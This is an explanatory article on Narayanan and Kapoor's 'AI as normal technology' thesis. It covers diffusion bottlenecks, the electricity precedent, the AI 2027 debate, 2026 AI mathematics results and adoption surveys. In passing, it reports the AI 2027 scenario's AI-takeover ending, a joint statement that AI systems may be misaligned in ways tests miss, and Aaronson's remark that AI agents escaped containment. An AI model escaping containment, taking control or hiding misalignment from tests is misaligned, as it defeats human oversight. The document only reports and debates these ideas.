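# Narayanan and Kapoor's "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology"

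## What is the guide, and what thesis does it restate?

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is a long newsletter post that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published on 9 September 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy; Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton. The guide explains and defends their earlier essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. In both, they argue that even if AI systems improve very fast, AI will change society profoundly but slowly, over decades, much as electricity did.

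Before the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and then a book (September 2024), which they describe as an effort to call out dubious and harmful AI applications already in use. They write that the essay became "the most influential thing either of us had ever done", and they took the response as a reason to turn from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. They renamed the newsletter after the essay and announced a book expanding it, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. They also wanted to clear up misreadings and answer the many people comparing the essay with a very different forecast.

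That forecast was *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario from a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project. It appeared on 3 April, about two weeks before the essay, but the timing was a coincidence, since the essay's date depended on a Knight Institute symposium. *Our first project*, the group's own summary of the scenario, lists AI agents by 2026, the complete automation of coding in early 2027 and an "intelligence explosion" late that year, with one ending in which AI takes over and another that is roughly a utopia. The explosion comes from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. Narayanan and Kapoor call the broader outlook the "superintelligence worldview". It holds that AI will soon far exceed human abilities and transform society largely by itself, and they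 chiefly dispute the claim that AI will do so by itself.

### From a capability to an effect on society

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (building products with those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product), and diffusion (the wider social process through which use spreads). By the time of the guide, they had settled on four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, mostly from programming, and pairs each stage with a way of measuring progress.

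| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation of organisations, laws and norms | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Two things also slow progress in methods. Researchers herd around popular ideas, as they did when the field sidelined neural networks for decades, and new approaches have to wait for hardware and money. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, so a run of better coding models does not count against it.

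Turning a model into a product is harder than it looks, because a system that can do a task is often far from doing it reliably. Where mistakes do no harm, developers can close this gap quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, falls between the two. It can rerun tests all night, but much of what people in an organisation know about its software isn't written down.

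Users then have to learn what the product is good for. In a later essay applying the framework to programmers, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report that engineers find supervising agents surprisingly slow and tiring. They cite a dataset in which only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in the version developers finally saved. Code from barely supervised agents introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by humans. The developers had volunteered to have their work logged, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession, but they give some idea of what users have to learn.

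Adaptation is the slowest stage because no user can complete it alone. A company that wants agents to write most of its code has to decide who specifies the work, who checks it and who is responsible for failures. Regulators and courts may have to decide some of this too. Narayanan and Kapoor think individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional change is much less predictable. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

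### Why the electric motor took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop work in the whole building. When electric motors arrived, owners at first just replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts.

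That swap could not save much, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Even an improved arrangement, with several motors each driving a small group of machines, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, which lowered total costs by less than 1%. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor and removing the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' estimates that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

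Few factories had got that far by then. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, a quarter in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Following the economic historian Paul David, Narayanan and Kapoor say the benefit did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station in 1882. Owners had to experiment to find new layouts and ways of controlling production, and they had to hire and train workers differently because workers had more autonomy.

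But reorganisation explains only part of the delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that scrapping a serviceable old plant was unprofitable. Power from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and wages rose steeply once mass immigration from Europe stopped. Productivity in American manufacturing, measured against labour and capital together, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after about three decades below 1%. Some of these causes have no obvious counterpart in AI. A software company, for example, doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out before trying a coding agent. The episode is therefore good evidence that large gains depend on reorganisation, but much weaker evidence that they must take decades to arrive.

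### The thesis, step by step

In the guide Narayanan and Kapoor compress the argument into a paragraph, which starts from a "long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact". Benefits and risks, they say, arise when someone deploys AI and not when someone develops it. A coding agent that nobody runs fixes no bugs and deletes no databases. (For this to be true, "deployment" must cover an AI company's use of an unreleased agent on its own systems, which is wider than the everyday sense of launching a product.)

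Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that people have many chances to shape the outcome. The programmer who reviews an agent's work, the employer who limits what it can access and the legislature that decides who pays for damage can all act after the model exists. So they want people to worry less about how fast capabilities develop and put more effort into deployment.

Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, such as the permissions it holds, the law, or the time a drug trial takes. A system cannot remove these by improving its own technical design, and Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that this would hold even under recursive self-improvement. They write that such limits "are (and should be) external", which is both a description and a recommendation. Their earlier essay had already presented "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its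 foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. This combination makes the thesis hard to test. Suppose governments and firms dropped most of their checks and AI then remade the economy in three years. The prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody had followed the prescription.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim "very weak", almost a tautology for anyone who already thinks this way about technology. That seems fair for the causal chain, but the timescale is a stronger claim, because someone can accept every link in the chain and still think that people will get through the four stages in five years.

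Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict a good deal. They describe what they take to be the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it, and they leave military AI out of the analysis. The essay goes as far as a world in which AI is much more advanced than today's and people and organisations remain in control. They say they do not know what follows. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. When *AI 2027* asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025, and they will not supply a scenario for 2035 or 2045.

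### Two arguments that a reader can take separately

The thesis has consequences for the economy and for safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their arguments for the two are largely different. Both arguments share a few premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without a scientific breakthrough and without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend.

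A reader may therefore accept one half of the thesis and doubt the other, for example by thinking that companies will take twenty years to reorganise around coding agents but that one badly controlled agent could do enormous harm next year. The economic half has been better received. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought along these lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype.

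### Speeding up the wrong step

Narayanan and Kapoor expect early gains from AI to be modest even if the tools are good, because earlier technologies have already made workplaces efficient wherever that was easy. The step that AI speeds up is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, which regulation or some other outside constraint keeps in place.

The best numbers come from programming. In their essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. In earlier studies, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If agents cut that time to zero and nothing else changed, a team could produce between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much. Research on 100,000 developers using GitHub, a site for sharing code, found that agents increased lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30%. One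 would expect a 30% rise if writing code had been a little under a quarter of the work. Releases differ in size, so this check is rough, but the 30% figure fits the bottleneck account much better than the eightfold figure does.

The calculation assumes that deciding and delivering stay as slow as before, but a believer in rapid change will say that AI will speed them up next. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, making that decision no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. This is a forecast, and more capable systems could prove it wrong. They add that societies can choose to keep humans accountable, which restates their prescription.

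In some fields, people also use faster work to compete with rivals. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whose lawyers do better, so when both sides become more productive, both have to do more work for the same result. Their precedent is discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made each document cheaper to review, but there were far more documents, and lawyers could use requests and mass disclosures to run up the other side's costs. In large cases, average litigation costs at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. They concede that the evidence is too thin to show that digitisation caused the rise, but it does show that cheaper review did not bring the total down.

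In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the yearly output of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They admit that all of these measures are imperfect proxies. Their explanation is that researchers can read only so much, and that unfamiliar ideas are easier to miss when there are so many papers. If they are right, an AI tool that helps each scientist publish more may help that scientist compete for attention and jobs but slow the field down. They compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

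Narayanan and Kapoor want institutional bottlenecks reformed. In November 2026 they founded a non-profit, STABL, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani to study these bottlenecks and ways to fix them. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They complain that most people who notice this don't go on to ask how to make the trials faster.

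## What do the authors say readers got wrong?

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to readers who they say misunderstood their thesis. From the start, some took the word "normal" to mean that AI is dull. Others treated every disappointing product as evidence for the thesis, classed Narayanan and Kapoor as AI sceptics, or asked for a scenario with dates and thought less of the thesis when they didn't get one.

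### "Normal" does not mean dull or predictable

Narayanan and Kapoor say that by calling AI normal they never meant "nothing to see here, move along". Cars and social media had large effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects came from how people and the technology interacted. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's design determines its effects on society. They write that AI's effects on society in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if one considers only the spread of its existing capabilities.

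Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by "AI psychosis", a loose name for the delusions some people developed while talking to chatbots that flattered and agreed with them. They had discussed mental health and addiction in their book, but they say that expecting some harm of this kind is very different from knowing which harm will appear and how to avoid it. The manipulation of elections with AI, which many people had expected soon, had not happened when they wrote.

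They also point to "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. This is one forecast by one person. It suggests that social effects are hard to foresee, but also that people should listen when Kokotajlo forecasts capabilities.

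Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if nobody can foresee the harms, policymakers should aim for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb unexpected harms and adapt to them. A regulator in 2021 could hardly have written a rule against AI psychosis, but one with good reports of harm and the power to act on them might have caught it early. The essay recommended resilience mainly against possible catastrophes, and in the guide Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clear that it also matters for more diffuse harms.

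Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to signal that they oppose people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology.

Even so, the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, which may well be a good one, is strange enough that "normal" describes it poorly. In November 2025 they and three of the *AI 2027* writers published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. But when machines took over physical labour, people could move into work that needed thinking, and it isn't obvious what work they would move into if machines did most of the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people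 will control the systems and decide how to use them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting.

Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes a related worry from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. Zuckerman sympathises with the argument but thinks "normal" implies that AI systems behave in understandable ways, like technologies people have seen before. The guide doesn't really answer him, because its correction concerns AI's effects on society and his worry is about how the systems behave. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe the implication either. They signed the joint statement, which advises treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, often in ways that tests will miss.

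Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects on political grounds. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argues that calling AI normal implies that technology moves inevitably towards "progress" and people just have to get used to it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America while engineers presented themselves as neutral. She also asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and the essay. She thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps the public has just got used to the claims.

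Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous in equating normal with "mundane", a meaning Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out fourteen months earlier. They agree with her that people have a choice, but they mostly mean a choice about how to adopt AI. In announcing their research lab, STABL, Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but complain that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks "technology-enabled societal progress". Watters's objection has some force against this part of their outlook, which would offer little support to a teacher who wants no AI in the classroom at all.

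### Why neither GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should count

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome support on those grounds. Their argument doesn't depend on how fast capabilities improve, so a weak model doesn't strengthen it. They also wondered how good people's evidence could have been if a single product update changed their view of where AI was going.

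Narayanan and Kapoor thought GPT-5 was a success in a different way. OpenAI had concentrated on usability, notably with a switcher that decides for the user when a question needs a slower "thinking" model. It was also sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides. They took this as a sign that AI companies, which had hoped superintelligence would remove the barriers to adoption, were reluctantly accepting the hard work of overcoming them.

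They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. Breakthroughs did come in 2026, in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof took a straightforward query to a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 372 papers of results.

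On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. At dinner the evening before, someone had asked the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls warning against being sure of such things. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the day after the announcement. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic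 counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

Breakthroughs in capability hardly come larger, but their practical effects are harder to find. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October papers. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful if and when mathematicians understood them, which puts human learning between the result and its use, just where Narayanan and Kapoor would put it. (Cryptography may be different, since a mathematical discovery there can weaken systems already in use.)

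Mathematicians have felt the effects quickly. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* describes a profession in "turmoil" from the middle of May, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes a mix of fascination and unease. Institutions have moved more slowly. In December three computer scientists were still surveying their colleagues about how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change. More theorems may also not mean progress. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes up the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding and theorems are only a means to it, in which case AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

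All this is compatible with the thesis, but it is a weak test of it. Proving a theorem requires no patients, customers or regulator, and a computer can check whether the proof is correct. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the barriers AI faces, it should get furthest in a field with so few of them, and its success there is little evidence of how it will do in hospitals or courts.

The breakthroughs do count against some of their other claims, though. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that large language models "seem to be nowhere close" to "Eureka moments", in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between apparently unrelated fields. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős problems and offered his explanations as hypotheses. The Riemann hypothesis breakthrough came four months later. It is hard to tell whether the 17 million lines of Lean contain a Eureka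 moment, but anyone relying on his account of AI's limits would have had a poor idea of what was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor use their view of those limits to argue that recursive self-improvement is still far off, so they can't treat every breakthrough as irrelevant.

Aaronson (2026) makes a sharper complaint in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved the great open problems of mathematics. Now that such things have happened, he is tired of the "neverending shell game" in which people say each new feat never mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor have a decent defence, because they said before any of these results that a breakthrough shouldn't count. But because they ruled out so much evidence in advance, they need to say clearly what evidence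 they would accept.

### Scepticism and the middle ground

Commentators often treat *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* as opposites, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor look like the sceptics. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had used the two to represent rival visions of the coming years. When he had Narayanan on his podcast in October 2026, for an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power*, the question was still whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody outside the "Silicon Valley bubble" could see them as sceptics. They compare AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence, and they think their expectations for jobs are at the aggressive end of economists' views.

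Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that readers can find a sensible position by going halfway. In their view, each side has a coherent account of how technology changes society, and combining pieces of both may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Suppose someone splits the difference and predicts that AI will remake the whole economy in ten years. That is far too fast if institutions limit the pace of change, but if a superintelligence can push institutions aside, it is hard to see why it would need so long. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if their own account is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale.

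The warning against mixed positions seems right about explanations but wrong about degrees of belief. A reader can give *AI 2027* a one-in-four chance of being right, just as a doctor can hesitate between two diagnoses without believing that the patient has half of each. Barriers also vary by field, so someone could expect them to fall quickly in software and hold for decades in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for at least one mixed position when they say that readers may accept their economic argument without their safety argument.

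Other critics reject the line altogether. The computer scientist Ben Recht, whom Farrell also quotes, describes both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as "ridiculous extremes". Farrell borrows from the statistician Cosma Shalizi the idea that the Singularity, the moment when runaway technology overturns human life, has already happened as the Industrial Revolution, and he adds that it is still going on. He thinks language models are "social technologies" like markets and bureaucracies, which are vast systems that process information and are indifferent to the people in them. His view isn't a compromise between the essay and *AI 2027*. It holds that adoption is slow because people fight over which changes should happen and who gains. Farrell finds that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about such consequences. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) have since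 developed the position at greater length in *AI as Social Technology*.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had replaced the line with a chart of their own. Kapoor and colleagues plot how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who believe in an all-powerful superintelligence score high only on potential, and defenders of existing institutions score high only on bottlenecks. STABL's founders place themselves where both scores are high. The chart is fairer to them than the line was, but it also makes their position look much like the sensible combination many readers had been asking for.

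### No scenario for 2035

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the superintelligence worldview. In that worldview, technology drives history by itself, so one can try to work out where it leads. Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions shape the future, so very different outcomes remain possible, including the one in *AI 2027*.

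The *AI 2027* writers consider the lack of a detailed scenario a deficiency, and it does make the thesis hard to test. A forecast that names a year can be checked in that year, but a forecast of slow change over decades is hard to refute until most of those decades have passed. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a detailed story about 2045 would be worthless. But they could still commit to a few numbers, such as how far the time needed to test a new drug would have to fall by 2035 for them to give up the thesis.

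### Can an "almost tautological" thesis be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis seems obvious to them, and they state it because the opposite seems just as obvious to the other side. But they don't really claim that it is a tautology. They admit in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

A critic who blogs as theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that it is almost tautological that no jobs will be left if AI can eventually do everything a human can, only better, and that some will be left if it can't. The dispute then comes down to how far capabilities will go, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said was not the main issue.

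In the joint statement, they moved towards accepting this. The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo and two of his co-writers, and wrote the first draft. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, as well as they can but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

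| Subject | What both sides agreed | Where they still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores don't show that AI can do the job; the *AI 2027* writers take some tests as important evidence about automating AI research |
| Everyday errands | At the end of 2029 AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | The *AI 2027* writers expect a fix within about ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
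| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it as the last defence | Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other controls; the *AI 2027* writers expect those to fail against strong AGI |
| Self-improving AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | The *AI 2027* writers expect an explosion of capabilities; Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data |

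Defenders of the thesis have said what would prove it wrong, but that condition will be difficult to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether something is strong AGI depends partly on its environment, and they have argued that people may not know even afterwards whether anyone has built AGI. They add that their framework might survive if strong AGI arrived more gradually. If both sides expect AI to be normal until strong AGI arrives, an uneventful 2028 won't show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor make one firmer prediction, that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which would take decades to confirm.

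Both sides thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture about six months after they published the statement. One could object that mathematics isn't strictly science, or that Alpöge was working alongside Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, but the May disproof was autonomous, and they seem to have been wrong by well over two years. The error doesn't favour *AI 2027*, which made it too, but it shows that Narayanan and Kapoor can badly underestimate capabilities even when they are trying to be cautious.

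### Measuring the present

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people measured AI than predicted it. In the guide they announced a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which benchmarks AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross the capability thresholds needed to transform a particular field. They said that crossing one might not be enough to transform the field, but that it would "much more acutely stress" their claims about non-technical barriers.

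In 2026 they were pursuing the same aim through the CRUX project, which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). CRUX researchers give agents long, messy tasks in the real world, starting with building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. Narayanan's team has also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a company can work with, or fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which it mostly can't. Narayanan reports that over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

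CRUX's most ambitious test so far concerned AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a tiny sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and that the team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself.

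STABL's researchers plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models. A better result would show that agents had become more capable at research, but not whether institutions could still hold them back. To assess that, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence on how fast AI is spreading through the economy and how it is affecting jobs.

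## Is AI being adopted as slowly as the guide says?

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change rests partly on their claim that people are adopting AI much more slowly than the headlines suggest. They call the debate about this "surreal" because each side grows more certain as more evidence comes in. Surveys now provide good support for their view that most people use AI lightly, but less for their views on how many people use it and how fast that number is growing.

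Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a capability by adding it to a product, and can make it available to hundreds of millions of existing users overnight. The capability diffuses only as people use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how many people use it, for how long and for what. Counting accounts doesn't measure this, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts the same as a programmer who runs it all day.

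### Who used the "thinking" models?

Their most striking figure concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They write that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered these models, less than 1% of users were using them on any given day. The number comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave under 1% for free users and 7% for subscribers to the Plus plan (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2025). Narayanan mentioned both tiers in a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, but the guide includes only the lower figure. Leaving out subscribers hardly changes the total. According to OpenAI documents quoted by Willison (2024), the company had about 10 million paying users when some 350 million people used its services each month. At that ratio, subscribers would add only about 0.2 percentage points.

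The more awkward fact is what happened next. Altman was describing a change, and within days of GPT-5's release, with its automatic model switcher, the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the low figures showed that new skills and changed workflows are "the real bottleneck", but people don't acquire skills in a few days. Many of them had apparently just never opened the menu. The guide credits the switcher with the increase, which is fair, but it means that low use can reflect a bad menu, which a company can fix in one release. (Sending people's questions to a better model doesn't teach them what to ask it, of course.)

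### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

Narayanan and Kapoor are harshest about a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far ahead of other famous apps, and their objections hold up well. They point out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until other people join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged for it. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads then turned out to be "something of a dud". Their main objection is that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around a tool, so the chart can't show that the usual barriers to adoption have weakened.

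Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up figure compares two different measures. They write that a year later ChatGPT had "apparently only grown from 100M to 200M users", so the curve must have flattened sharply. The first 100 million was an estimate of *monthly* users in January 2023, which the bank UBS made from web traffic data, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The 200 million was a count of *weekly* users that OpenAI announced 19 months later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says ChatGPT's weekly users have grown to 200 million* (2024). A weekly count is normally lower than a monthly one because it misses people who visit only occasionally.

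*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) gives a figure for weekly use at the end of 2024, and the news report *OpenAI launches GPT-5 free to all ChatGPT users* gives one for August 2025.

| Date | Users | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users, outside estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users |
| June 2024 | 350 million | Monthly users of all OpenAI services |
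| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users |
| December 2024 | Over 300 million | Weekly users |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users |

ChatGPT's growth did slow after the first rush, from gaining about 50 million monthly users each month to gaining about 15 million, but it later sped up. ChatGPT gained about 11 million weekly users a month between November 2023 and August 2024, and about 50 million a month in the first eight months of 2025. The guide came out a month after the 700 million figure and doesn't mention it. User counts don't measure what people do with ChatGPT, but if the slowdown is evidence of slow adoption, the later acceleration is evidence against it.

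### From 40% of adults to 2% of working hours

The essay has a better example of why frequency of use matters. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently, so it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

All these numbers come from the first version of the paper by Bick and his colleagues. To get from hours to productivity, they assumed that AI makes people 25% more productive at the tasks they use it for, the median result of five randomised studies, as VentureBeat quotes them. A quarter of 0.5 is 0.125, and a quarter of 3.5 is 0.875. So the small productivity figure in the essay is an estimate of hours multiplied by a number from experiments on particular kinds of work, not a measurement of what AI did for the economy.

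In February 2025, two months before the essay appeared, Bick and colleagues revised the share of working hours to between 1 and 5%. They had also asked people how many more hours they would have needed to do last week's work without AI. Users reported savings worth 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% across all workers, though these figures are rough because people can only guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. The economists used a model to estimate a potential productivity gain of 1.1% from these savings. The final published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* widens the range of hours again, to between 1 and 7%. The essay relied on the lowest of the three sets of estimates, although a newer one was already available.

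The same team has continued its surveys. The figures below come from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the team's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
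| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The latest figures work out to about two and a half hours of AI-assisted work and just under an hour saved per 40-hour week, averaged over everyone, including people who don't use AI. That is far less than a reader might assume from "62% of adults", and it is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the time saved grew by about half in eighteen months.

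The economists describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. Some of the gaps between what AI can do and how much people use it seem to reflect barriers the essay describes. Based on its capabilities, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 16.8% do, and the economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work. They also find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This fits a slow learning curve and suggests that use will deepen as today's beginners gain experience.

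The comparison with earlier technologies depends on what is counted. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that generative AI reached 40% of adults in two years, while the personal computer reached 20% in three, but they say that computers were expensive and that people may have used them for more hours. Bick and colleagues agree about the cost. In their 2025 revision, they found that use at work was about equal, with 27% of workers using AI in 2024 and 25% using computers in 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released. In the published version, AI is ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI adoption may have been "much slower" when measured by hours of use is hard to check, because the main questions in the 1984 survey asked only whether people used a computer.

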